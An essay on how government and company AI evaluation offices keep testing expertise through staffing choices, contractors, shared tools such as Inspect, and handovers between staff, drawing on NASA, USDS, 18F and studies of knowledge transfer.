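The idea of a technical authority has lasted two decades at NASA, but its future is less secure than its age suggests. In February 2026, NASA announced that its safety advisory panel considered technical authority and the workforce among the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel thinks a technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, common standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel praised NASA's efforts in 2025 but worried about departures,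 changes of leadership and uncertain budgets. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will shrink the agency's staff to its smallest since 1960.

NASA is only one organisation and, unlike an AI company, it is a government agency. It also flew the same few shuttles for 30 years, so its engineers' knowledge probably stayed useful for much longer than an AI evaluator's does. But both face very similar pressure to meet launch dates. NASA's experience suggests that a rule guaranteeing independence can remain in place after the staff who made it useful have gone.

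### Which arrangement keeps skills alive?

A separate team is good at preserving skills that people learn from one another. If six evaluators work together, a newcomer can watch a colleague investigate a strange score, and somebody will probably remember a similar case from an earlier model. An evaluator who works alone in a product team has no colleague to learn from or to take over when they leave. Reorganising the product teams would also disrupt a separate team less, because its members would still work together even if they lost some of their contacts among the builders.

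These benefits disappear if the team has too little real work. Evaluators who see one finished model every few months may get out of practice, as paramedics did between injury calls. They would also fall behind on new training methods and the tools engineers use to run AI agents. Their tests might then produce misleadingly low scores. That would give the builders a good reason to stop consulting them, which would leave the evaluators with even less practice and make their next tests worse.

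How much contact evaluators need with the builders depends on what they are checking. Gomez and colleagues judge that checks of a model's abilities go out of date fastest, because models and the methods of attacking them keep changing. Checks of security and monitoring last longer, and checks of how a company makes decisions last longest. An auditor who examines whether bad results reach the board could therefore spend most of the year away from the builders, while someone who tests hacking ability probably can't stay away from new models for even a few months.

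Embedded evaluators have plenty of contact with new models, but they can still lose their testing skills if their host teams gradually give them other work, such as fixing product bugs. The ambulance study suggests that such work would do little to maintain those skills. Embedded evaluators may also get less practice at doubting convenient results, because doing so annoys their close colleagues.

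Managers can check for both problems. For a separate team, managers could ask when each member last tested an unreleased model with the builders' current tools. For embedded evaluators, managers could ask how much of the past month they spent on evaluation, and when they last argued with the host team over a result.

A company with only two or three evaluators should probably keep them together, under a manager who isn't responsible for the launch date, and seat them near the people training the next model. If it put one in each product team instead, every resignation would leave a product with nobody who knew how to test it.

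## Which mix of permanent, temporary and outside staff keeps expertise?

A testing office probably keeps its expertise best with a small group of permanent staff and a larger group of specialists who stay for two to four years. Permanent staff remember why the office works as it does, while the specialists bring recent experience of building AI models. Outside organisations can add a lot but can't easily replace the office. Nobody seems to have compared mixes of staff in AI testing. The closest evidence comes from American government technology units, a science agency that borrows academics, and a study of AI evaluation projects in Africa.

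### Six kinds of staff

The column on what an office loses is mostly inference.

| Kind of staff | Usual stay | What they bring | What the office loses when they go | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career officials | No fixed end | Knowledge of how government makes decisions | Contacts, and the reasons for past choices | Loyalty to their own ministry |
| Fixed-term specialists | Two to four years | Recent technical skill | Practised testers | They will soon need another job, perhaps at a company they test |
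| Staff on loan | Often one or two years | Current methods from a company or university | A link to that employer's experts | Their employer may gain or lose from their work |
| Fellows | One or two years | Recent training, at modest pay | Little, unless they ran something alone | They may hope to join a company under test |
| Contractors | The length of the contract | Extra hands or a rare skill | Anything they never explained to the staff | They want another contract |
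| Outside evaluators | As long as money and model access last | A second opinion | Methods and results they have not published | Companies control their access |

Career officials do not always stay when the government changes. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis studied records of 3.5 million American federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that career staff left more often in the first few years of a new administration, according to a summary from NBER (2017), an economics research body. An office may therefore lose expertise just when new ministers most need somebody to explain its work.

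The American testing office, CAISI, hires some of its testers for a fixed term. Its job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, allows extensions of up to four years without a new competition. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest. AISI's pay allowance, which doesn't count towards a pension, also suits people who plan to stay for a few years.

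Evaluators could have considerably more experience, on average, over a four-year term than over a two-year one. If they gained and lost experience at the rate paramedics did in the ambulance study, a complete beginner would average about 63% of their eventual level of useful experience over two years, and 79% over four. Specialists from AI companies aren't beginners, so they would probably gain less from a longer term.

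### What it costs to borrow staff

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, has long relied on borrowed scientists. Its inspector general's *Review of NSF's Use of Non Fed Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that about 300 of NSF's 2,000 staff in October 2024 were not federal employees, and that some of them supervised others. Most borrowed staff remain employees of their universities, and NSF reimburses the universities for most of their pay.

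Staff on this kind of loan are expensive. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that they made up about 12% of NSF's workforce but 17% of its staff costs between 2008 and 2017. On average, each cost about 50% more than other staff, though some of that gap may reflect seniority. An earlier audit by NSF OIG put the extra cost at over $36,000 a year per person compared with permanent employees. NSF was matching their university salaries and paying for travel, temporary housing and lost consulting income. Matching an AI company's salaries would cost far more.

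Borrowed executives also generally lacked a working knowledge of the government's culture and management processes, according to a 2010 NSF OIG report. NSF had left them out of its performance management system.

Borrowed staff can have direct conflicts of interest. NSF OIG's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) describes a borrowed official who recommended funding for a project she had supported in a letter to its leader. NSF's ethics official recommended ending her appointment. In AI testing, the equivalent would be a borrowed engineer who judges safeguards she helped build.

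It is unclear whether the benefits justify these costs. GAO could not easily separate the contributions of borrowed staff from those of permanent staff, because they worked in the same teams. It told NSF to plan the mix of the two and evaluate the benefits of borrowing staff. NSF mostly decides which research to fund, so its experience is better evidence about the cost and management of staff loans than about their value for AI testing.

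### Should a government hire from the companies it tests?

Staff who come from AI companies may go easy on their old employer. A tester who still owns shares in OpenAI would lose money if a bad result delayed its next model. Someone on leave from the company arguably has a worse conflict of interest, because they have a job there to go back to. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) raised this concern about Tech Force, a new American programme that brings technologists into government for up to two years, some of them on leave from companies.

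The reply is that governments have few other places to look. When the EU's AI Office was a few months old and needed a lead scientific adviser, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the EU's own institutions were highly unlikely to employ anyone with the right expertise. Britain, by contrast, had within three months of starting its own team hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, though that total doesn't show how good they were at testing.

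Petropoulos and Reddel are probably right about people who know how to train the newest models and elicit their capabilities, since few organisations outside the companies can afford to build such models. Their argument is much weaker for experts on viruses, nerve agents or statistics, whom a government can find in universities and its own laboratories.

Existing rules deal with part of the problem. Federal employees can't take pay from an outside employer or act on matters that could benefit them financially, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Company employees who join Tech Force must therefore resign or take unpaid leave. Many of them have shares or options that won't vest for several years. The programme expects that they can keep these, but ethics officials may have to judge each case. CAISI's testers must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and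 every year after.

Disclosure doesn't reveal which evaluators hope to work for a company they test. Tech Force's partners include OpenAI and xAI, and partner companies can commit to considering its former members for employment. An evaluator with six months left on a contract may not want to embarrass the company most likely to hire them next, so short terms create a conflict of interest even for people who have never worked in the industry. A compulsory wait before joining a tested company would reduce that conflict but also discourage some applicants.

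The best compromise is probably to hire former employees of AI companies, make them sell their shares, and keep them away from their old company's models for a year or two. This is difficult in a small office. If it has two hacking specialists and one came from OpenAI, the other must test OpenAI's models with nobody to check the work. Refusing to hire anyone from AI companies would avoid the problem, but would also rule out candidates like Collin Burns.

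### What did earlier tours of duty leave behind?

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He said such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

The US government had already tried this model in two technology units, both founded in 2014 after its health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, failed at launch. The US Digital Service (USDS), based in the White House, sent engineers and designers to help other agencies. 18F, part of the General Services Administration, built software for agencies and charged them for it. Most staff had two-year terms that they could extend once, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Will term limits transform government's digital service groups?* (2018). USDS limited all new hires to four years. In GovCIO's *USDS Developing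 Innovative Approach to Private-Sector Hiring*, its director of talent contrasted this with agencies where everyone had "been thinking the same way for 30-plus years".

By 2018 USDS had fewer applicants than under President Obama and had to look for candidates more actively, Nextgov/FCW reported. USDS reported that it had hired more than 700 specialists since 2014, that 230 were still there, and that more than 50 former members had taken new federal jobs in similar work. This suggests that roughly one in nine of the 470 or so who had left stayed in this kind of federal work. USDS could not make temporary jobs permanent, although other agencies sometimes did. The veterans' department, for example, made a former USDS deputy director its chief technology officer.

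The figures for 18F are harder to interpret because it was only three years old in June 2017, so hardly anyone could have been there longer. That month, the data for 18F and its parent organisation listed 36 people with less than a year of service, 129 with one to two years and 26 with three to four.

18F closed suddenly on 1 March 2025. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reports that it had about 85 staff and had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies by the previous spring. Its guides to modern software and the officials it had trained remained. Some of its products had become part of ordinary government, such as the system for managing .gov web addresses, which Accounting Today's *Trump shutters Obama-era tech office* mentions.

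Unfinished work did much worse. 18F was four months into replacing the unreliable software that case managers use to track children in a federal agency's care when the project was interrupted. The project needed two years, and the team had no chance to hand it over, according to 18F's *interrupted projects*.

Trump turned USDS into the US DOGE Service in January 2025 and gave it a new mission of cutting costs. In spring 2026 an official there said it had about 90 employees and was growing, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says*. But in September, Moynihan wrote in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* (2026) that it seemed inactive.

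Politicians made both changes. Term limits didn't cause them, and permanent jobs might not have kept the staff in their jobs. The US government lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles between Trump's return to office and mid-2026, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

The stronger criticism of tours of duty is that they let agencies avoid fixing their ordinary hiring. The Federation of American Scientists and Georgetown University's Beeck Center spoke to more than 100 people who had worked in government technology. The Federation's *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* concludes that hiring people for fixed terms is expedient but not sustainable. Teams had kept their work going through "oral histories" and temporary exceptions to the rules. The Federation's *Sacred Cows* adds that agencies kept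 calling in outside specialists when they should have been building their own competence. Most participants came from the units themselves, and people who felt strongly about the closures may have been keener to take part.

Supporters reply that people who leave are still useful. Nick Sinai, a former White House technology official, argued in 2018 that tours bring in more varied experience and that companies can benefit from what people learned in government. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, thinks young people don't plan 40-year careers. But FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people's approach to work* cites a Deloitte survey of over 23,000 younger workers in which stability was one of the top three career goals.

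Tech Force, Kupor's version of the model, had about 500 engineers at work in November 2026, up from about 60 in June but short of its goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Nobody has finished a two-year term yet, so it is too early to say how many will stay. The Institute for Law & AI suggests letting people who finish their terms apply for permanent jobs without open competition, ideally for up to three years afterwards. This would cost little and would address one of the weaknesses of USDS.

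Tours of duty suit AI testing less well than they suited these units. An engineer who repairs a benefits website can leave once it works and the agency can run it, but an AI testing office faces a new model every few months and needs someone who remembers what went wrong when it tested earlier ones.

### When the work goes to contractors

A government can also get its tests from a supplier. In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company, published a test of AI's chemistry risks through a partnership with the American testing office, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Scale is also a Tech Force partner, so it can nominate its own employees for temporary federal jobs. Such arrangements can provide skills that an office would need many months to recruit. But an office that stops building its own tests may lose the ability to recognise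 a bad one.

HealthCare.gov is a well-known warning about relying on outside staff. Contractors built much of the site, and it reportedly enrolled six people on its first day. The Partnership for Public Service's *Mobilizing Tech Talent* (2018) cites a GAO report that criticised the government's planning and its oversight of the contracts. The government then recruited more than 40 designers and engineers from the private sector and gave them four months to make the site work. Officials may have lacked the expertise to judge what they were buying, but bad planning can also make a project fail when it has plenty of experts.

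A supplier in another part of government can still have a reason to oversell. 18F told agencies on its website that "As federal employees, we don't have conflicts of interest", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). But by its own account, 18F got no money from Congress and relied on its customers' fees. In 2023 an inspector general found that 18F had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, a service for signing in to government websites, which had never met the required standard for checking people's identity. A customer with one good security engineer might have discovered this much earlier.

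Neither case shows how quickly an agency loses the ability to judge its suppliers. Measuring that would require comparing similar agencies that contract out different shares of their work. USDS trained more than 900 purchasing staff from over 50 agencies to improve the government's judgement, but the number trained doesn't show whether they bought better software.

For AI testing, a sensible minimum would be to have permanent staff repeat a sample of every contractor's tests. They should also own the code and the detailed results, so that another supplier could take over.

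### Can outside evaluators replace an in-house team?

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research avoid some of these problems. They can pay more than a government, and a new minister can't reorganise them. They also test several companies' models, so they can notice when a problem appears in more than one. But they choose their own research questions, and they need the companies' permission for most of their access. If one of them lost its funding or turned to other work, a government that relied on it would still have its published reports but no one to run new tests.

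*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) defines independence for outside evaluators as freedom from a company's influence, together with the ability to run and repeat their tests and to keep going over time. The researchers used public documents to examine who designed twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025, and who controlled each project's money, computers and access to models.

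All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources. One language benchmark, IrokoBench, relied on free computing credits from five separate sources. Only two projects reached what the researchers call high independence. A Ugandan study of speech recognition had a foundation grant, and a South African language project used its university's own hardware and depended on volunteers. Both controlled their resources as well as the design. Where Africans controlled only the design, independence was at most partial.

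Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. For the most recent, in July 2025, Kenya's institute built new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any models. There is no record of Canada running models in any of the three tests either, so national wealth can't fully explain the difference in roles. Both institutes may have chosen their roles, but people who write tasks and never run them get little practice at telling whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a broken test.

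The researchers conclude that independent evaluation needs standing teams with their own computing power and multi-year mandates. Short grants can pay for a good test of one model, but not for repeating the test when the company updates the model. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a lasting mandate but, as far as public records show, no computing power of its own.

This argument is convincing, but the twelve projects can't prove it. None combined a permanent team, its own computing power and a lasting mandate, so the researchers had no such case to compare with the rest. They also acknowledge that projects without secure resources were bound to score badly, because their definition of independence includes the ability to repeat tests. METR and Apollo are far better connected than most of these projects, but a government that wants to rely on them should still ask whether they could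 test next year's models without a new grant or agreement.

Outside evaluators are more useful as a check on an in-house team than as a replacement for one. Even a government that bought all its testing would need staff who could judge the test reports and explain them to ministers.

### Which skills have to stay?

A single test can require several professions. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a machine-learning engineer has to get the best performance out of the model. A chemist then judges whether its instructions would work, since a fluent answer may contain a mistake that would make them fail. A measurement specialist works out whether the model is really better than the last one or scored higher by chance. An official has to know who can act on the result and how soon they need it.

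CAISI recruits a range of specialists, including engineers, hacking and biosecurity experts, structural biologists and measurement researchers. It doesn't have to employ all of them full time, because specialists from other agencies can join its tests through a joint taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Borrowing a government chemist for a month creates fewer conflicts of interest than borrowing an engineer from a company under test.

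Hiring rules can distort the mix. CAISI's job notice for testers requires IT experience and doesn't count education as a qualification, so an excellent biologist with little computing experience might not qualify. The job also combines designing evaluations, maintaining software and briefing officials. Someone who can do all three is very useful in a small office but will be hard to replace.

These skills probably go out of date at different speeds. Knowing how to get the most out of the newest models may be useful for only a year or two, so it makes sense to keep hiring people who have just done it elsewhere. Chemistry and statistics change more slowly. Knowing how a ministry makes decisions can stay useful for a decade, and NSF's experience suggests that temporary staff tend to arrive without it. This is a good reason to make the officials permanent, but an office also needs some permanent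 technical staff to judge its contractors and train newcomers.

### How small can the permanent core be?

No study gives a number, so what follows is inference. A government office that tests for several kinds of danger seems to need permanent staff for at least five jobs:

- designing tests and explaining strange results
- looking after the software and secure computers
- judging hacking results
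- judging results in biology and chemistry
- managing suppliers and taking findings to the people who decide

A team with five jobs should have ten people, two who can do each job. If permanent staff stay for about six years on average, each has a one-in-six chance of leaving in any year. With one person per job, the chance that at least one job loses its only expert within a year is 60%. With two, the chance that at least one job loses both experts in the same year is about 13%. The real risk is higher, because departures tend to cluster.

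Ten permanent staff is also a reasonable number for training newcomers. If the other 20 people in an office of 30 served two-year terms, about ten of them would be replaced each year, giving each permanent member one newcomer to train. With only five permanent staff, 12 or 13 people would be replaced each year, and each permanent member would have to train two or three. If all 30 served two-year terms, half the office would be new every year, and nobody would have been there for a test run three years earlier.

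A smaller office could combine some of the jobs. With four permanent posts, for instance, it might employ two test designers who also maintain the software and two officials who manage suppliers. It would have to borrow chemists and hacking experts, and it could not test as many models.

Permanent posts protect an office against ordinary resignations, but not against a government that wants to close it. Even ten permanent staff would not have saved 18F. To guard against closure, an office needs a basis in law and multi-year funding.

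## How does know-how pass from one team or generation of staff to the next?

Even permanent staff eventually leave, so an evaluation office needs ways to pass on what they know. People seem to pass on judgement best by working together on a real test, while documents and software mostly save the next person time. The best field studies of how know-how passes between staff come from pizza shops, a consultancy, a sales firm and an oil company. Nobody appears to have measured how well these methods work for AI evaluators.

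An office can use five routes. The table is partly inference from the studies described below.

| Route | What it carries well | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a person to another team | Skill, judgement and contacts | Whatever depended on the person's old colleagues and tools |
| Working side by side | Tacit knowledge, such as when to distrust a result | Anything that doesn't come up while the two people are together |
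| Written records | Facts, methods and the reasons the writer thought to give | Skills the writer can't describe, and reasons that seemed too obvious to mention |
| Shared tools | Exact tasks and scoring that anyone can run again | Why the designer built them that way |
| Set routines | A dependable order of work, even with new staff | Knowing when to depart from the routine |

### Why good practice often stays where it is

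*The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) analysed a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all franchises of the same corporation but with ten different owners. As stores gained experience, each pizza cost them less to make. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners.

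The corporation presumably gave every store much the same instructions, so these lessons probably spread in some other way. An owner has a reason to tell all their stores about a cheaper method, and managers who work for the same owner are more likely to meet. The Liberty shipyards, which had separate managements, also gained nothing from one another once production had begun. If AI testing is similar, lessons will pass more easily between two teams under one head of evaluation than between rival companies or national institutes, unless evaluators publish their methods.

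Good practice can also fail to spread inside a single company. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied 122 attempts to copy a practice from one unit to another in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The 38 practices included procedures for developing software. He sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice, the unit that was adopting it and a third party, and received 271 replies. He then estimated how strongly each obstacle was linked to a difficult transfer:

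- The receiving unit lacked the background knowledge to use the practice (a weight of 0.54).
- It was unclear exactly why the practice worked (0.34).
- The two units had a distant or difficult relationship (0.33).
- The receiving unit was unmotivated (0.18).
- The unit that had the practice was unmotivated (0.05).

When know-how fails to spread, managers usually blame unwillingness, complaining for instance that staff reject anything invented elsewhere. Szulanski concludes that units more often fail to learn from each other because they don't know how than because they don't want to.

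His main analysis could use only 87 of the 271 questionnaires because many of the others had gaps. A second analysis, using 142, gave the same top three obstacles. A more serious problem is that he found few abandoned transfers. An unwilling manager may well stop a transfer, so the study probably understates how much motivation matters.

The two biggest obstacles to passing on know-how are likely to be serious in AI evaluation. Elicitation is partly a craft, so even good testers probably can't always say why a method worked. A newcomer who has never tested a model may not know which parts of a colleague's method are essential.

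Szulanski also found that units that were good at holding on to their routines had slightly more trouble adopting new ones. He suggests they first had to unlearn the old ones. A team with excellent habits for testing chatbots might have the same trouble when it starts testing agents.

The best time for personal contact depends on how well the two sides get on. *Overcoming Stickiness*, which covers 116 transfers in eight companies, found that close contact at the start helped when it was unclear why a practice worked, but made the transfer harder when relations were poor. Judging by its numbers, the study appears to have reused much of Szulanski's survey, so it may not be independent support for his findings. Still, when an evaluator leaves after a dispute, the successor might do better to start with the records and let a colleague they both trust arrange the first conversations.

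### Documents, conversations and moves

*Different Knowledge, Different Benefits* (Haas and Hansen, 2007) compared documents with personal advice in 182 teams bidding for new contracts at a management consultancy. Teams could search the firm's database or ask colleagues for help. Good documents saved time but did not improve the bids. Advice from experienced colleagues improved the bids and made the team look more competent to clients, but it did not save time.

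Documents helped less when the team had to rework them heavily, and advice helped less when the adviser made little effort. *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance*, which also examined 182 of the consultancy's bids, found that highly experienced teams were more likely than inexperienced ones to lose a bid if they used such help. They may have had less to learn from it.

Consultants and evaluators both do unfamiliar projects to tight deadlines, so these results probably apply to evaluators better than those from pizza stores. An evaluator who has four days to test a model would benefit from a colleague's code. If the score then looks strange, an hour with someone who has seen a similar case is likely to help more than another document.

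People often don't ask for that hour. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with sales agents (more than 650, according to an early version, *Fostering Productive Interactions*). Some agents had short, structured meetings in which they asked a randomly chosen partner about sales techniques. Their sales rose by over 15% on average, and the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Agents gained most when their partner was a high performer.

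Other pairs could earn a bonus for raising their joint sales. They sold more during the experiment but not afterwards, and adding the bonus to the meetings raised sales little more than the meetings alone did. This fits Szulanski's view that motivation is rarely the main obstacle. Sandvik told Tulane's Freeman School in *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* that sharing an office isn't always enough and that managers have to arrange the exchange. An evaluation team could have each newcomer bring one puzzling test log to an experienced colleague every week. The gains might be smaller than in sales, because a sales agent soon finds out whether a technique works, while an evaluator may never learn the right score.

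The most direct way to pass on know-how is to move an expert. *Transferring Knowledge by Transferring Individuals* studied engineers who moved between units of a large multinational, which Tuck School of Business' *The Nuances of Knowledge Transfer* describes as an oil company with an internal job market. Units chose applicants mainly for their skill at drilling wells, but some of these engineers also had expertise in innovative drilling technologies. Units that received this expertise tended to perform better.

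A newcomer's expertise could make up for a unit's weaknesses when the unit used only familiar technologies, but when it introduced new ones, that expertise worked best combined with the unit's own strengths. AI evaluation is usually closer to the second case, so an institute that recruits one expert in testing a new type of agent shouldn't expect that person to make up for a weak team.

### What Inspect keeps, and what it leaves out

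Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, is the field's best example of a shared tool. It includes building blocks for writing tests, more than 200 ready-made evaluations and a results viewer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*. Designers can store a test's tasks, model instructions, permitted tools and scoring rules. The software also logs each run, so a colleague can review an old test years later.

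For example, an evaluation might stop a model after 200 steps. The code preserves the limit, and the log shows which attempts reached it. But unless the designer wrote down the reason for the limit, a successor couldn't tell from either whether 200 steps were enough for the model to show what it could do or were all the team's budget allowed.

Reading logs also takes skill. Suppose a model finds the right password in a file that an earlier test left behind. An automatic scorer would count this as a success. The log contains evidence of the mistake, but somebody has to look for it and realise what it means.

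Inspect Evals is a public library of AI tests. People who think a test is faulty upload logs that demonstrate the problem, and the maintainers review the logs to judge how serious it is and what caused it, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. The library now accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. This may mean reviewing other people's tests takes more expert time than writing them.

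Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that public tools can outlast the institution that made them. Inspect already offers some support for this. A new version came out in May 2026, well after AISI's change of name and remit, under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026). Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains the test library. If the government closed AISI, others could legally continue both projects, though they would need money and staff to keep them up to date.

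Rost also points out that this protection is limited, because a tool gives its users no authority to act on what they find. A nonprofit could use Inspect to show that a newly released model is good at hacking, but not to get the next model before release or to make a minister read the result.

Some know-how is too sensitive to put in public tools. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, recommends that the two institutes by default share software like Inspect and lessons about running an institute, but decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because a leak could show criminals how to get dangerous help from a model. An institute may therefore be unable to publish the elicitation methods that a successor most needs. It would have to keep them in secure internal records and make sure that several people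 know how to use them.

### Testing together across borders

National institutes can also learn from one another by testing models together. In the three joint tests by their international network, an institute's role determined how much practice it got. Adan and colleagues report that Singapore ran all the multilingual tests in February 2025, in ten languages, on its own platform, wrote the guide for judging answers and built the tool that calculated the results. Kenya judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili.

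More institutes ran tests themselves in the July exercise, which covered AI agents. Britain and Singapore led it, Australia ran independent tests, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations on them. Running tests trains staff better than judging someone else's results.

Automatic scoring in the exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Speakers of these languages are best placed to notice such errors. Yet no Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya had to rely on scoring tools designed elsewhere. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

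It may be wise to copy a test exactly before adapting it to local needs. Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, analysed 122 transfers inside companies and found, to their surprise, that adapting a practice made it harder to transfer across borders. An institute that first reproduces a partner's result in English will know that its software works. If the scores change when it translates the tasks, it can then investigate the translation. But institutes that all use the same method may all miss the same danger. Thurnherr mentions this risk and thinks several institutes should check some results separately.

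Joint testing only works as training if it continues. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise that the network had published. The institutes may still be testing together privately. If they have stopped, the newer members may already have lost some of what they learned.

### Did training 400 officials change anything?

Know-how also has to reach the officials who use test results. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, and a colleague developed training that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Wallich says demand was high, and he links the training to government efforts to give officials a basic understanding of what the most advanced AI can do.

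This kind of training could address the biggest obstacle in Szulanski's study, the receiver's lack of background knowledge. An official who doesn't know what elicitation is could easily mistake a low score for proof that a model is safe.

But no published evidence shows that the training changed how officials work. The figure of 400 measures attendance and comes from one of the course's designers. According to Argote's review of the research, summarised by Carnegie Mellon University in *New Framework Predicts Success of Knowledge Transfer in Organizations* (2023), people need an opportunity to learn, a reason to do so and a suitable method. Attendance shows that officials had the opportunity, and high demand suggests they were motivated, but neither shows that they understood the material well enough to use it.

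If more people apply than the course can take, the government could cheaply test whether the course works. It could choose participants by lottery and, six months later, ask both them and the people still waiting to write advice based on the same AI test report. Experts who didn't know who had taken the course could then check whether each adviser noticed the report's main weaknesses.

### When AI agents run the tests

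AI agents can write the code for a test, run it and search the logs for problems. AISI also appears to publish a guide to Inspect for AI models to read. No study seems to have examined how using agents this way affects evaluators' skills, so what follows is inference.

AI agents could help a team preserve its know-how. A designer who delegates a test to an agent has to write instructions that make sense without years of shared experience, and a successor can read them too. The agent's log can record which options it tried and why it rejected them, though its stated reasons may be incomplete or wrong. An agent can also compare a new log with thousands of old ones, which would help the team recognise a fault that nobody on the current staff has seen.

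When a team stores its know-how as written instructions for an AI agent, preserving that know-how depends on the agent as well as the files. If a company replaces the agent's underlying model, the same instructions may produce a different test, so the team should rerun a few old evaluations to check that the new agent gets similar results. Using an agent from the company whose model is being tested also creates a conflict of interest, and the two models may share blind spots.

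A greater worry is that people stop practising when agents run the tests. Suppose six evaluators run 60 tests a year, or ten each. If agents take over 54 of them, each person runs one a year, and a newcomer needs ten years to get the experience that used to take one. Some of that experience was probably dull and taught them little, but evaluators may also learn from dull tests what a normal log looks like, which they need to know to recognise an abnormal one.

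Managers may not notice the loss for a long time, because the agents will keep producing plausible reports. The errors in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili show why someone must still be able to check an automatic result. As a precaution, staff could run a random sample of tests by hand before they see the agent's results. If each of the six did three a year, they would check 18 of the 60 tests. Newcomers should do more than the others, even though an agent would be faster.

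### Handing over one evaluation

In a hypothetical handover, Maria is leaving an institute in eight weeks. She designed its test of whether a model can break into a small company's network. The test has 30 tasks, and the model gets up to 200 steps for each. Her successor, Tom, is a good programmer who has run tests but never designed one.

1. **Week 1: the software.** Tom reruns the test on an older model with Maria's settings. The model solves 15 tasks, the same number as when Maria tested it. He now knows that he has working copies of the tasks and the scoring, but he can't tell why the limit is 200 steps.
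2. **Week 2: the written record.** Maria explains the limit in a short design note. An earlier model was still making progress on four tasks after 100 steps, but solved nothing more between 200 and 300. She forgets to mention that the server for task 17 sometimes starts late, because she restarts it out of habit.
3. **Weeks 3 to 6: working side by side.** They test a new model, which solves only 11 tasks. Tom is ready to report that it is worse than the old one. Maria reads the logs and sees that in six of the failed tasks, the model stopped early to ask for permission to continue. She changes the instructions to say that nobody will reply, and it solves five of the six. She then restarts the server for task 17, and it solves that as well. The score is now 17.
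4. **Weeks 7 and 8: working alone.** Tom tests another model without help and reports a score of 18. Maria checks his logs and finds that the model solved one task by reading an answer left over from an earlier run. The correct score is 17. Tom writes a program that deletes such files before each test.

| Route | What it saved | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect or similar software | The tasks, settings, scoring and old logs | The reason for the 200-step limit |
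| Design note | That reason, and the evidence for it | The fault in task 17 |
| Working side by side | How to recognise a model that is waiting for permission, and the server fault | The leftover answer, which hadn't yet come up |
| Maria's review of Tom's solo test | The danger of leftover answers | Problems that only a future model will cause |

A routine for checking suspiciously low scores, such as having a second person read the logs before anyone reports the score, would have made Tom look again at the 11, although he might not have known what to look for. It would not have caught the leftover answer, because that error made a score too high.

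Tom could still ask Maria about unforeseen problems if she moved to another team in the institute, but if she joined an AI company, she could no longer properly advise him on tests of that company's models.

Eight weeks may be too short, and many employees leave with less notice. In *Older workers and extended working life*, an interview study about retirement, one manager suggested that a successor should work alongside a departing employee for the employee's last six months. An institute can't count on six months' warning of a resignation, so it could assign a second person to every important evaluation from the start and have that person and the designer take turns running it.
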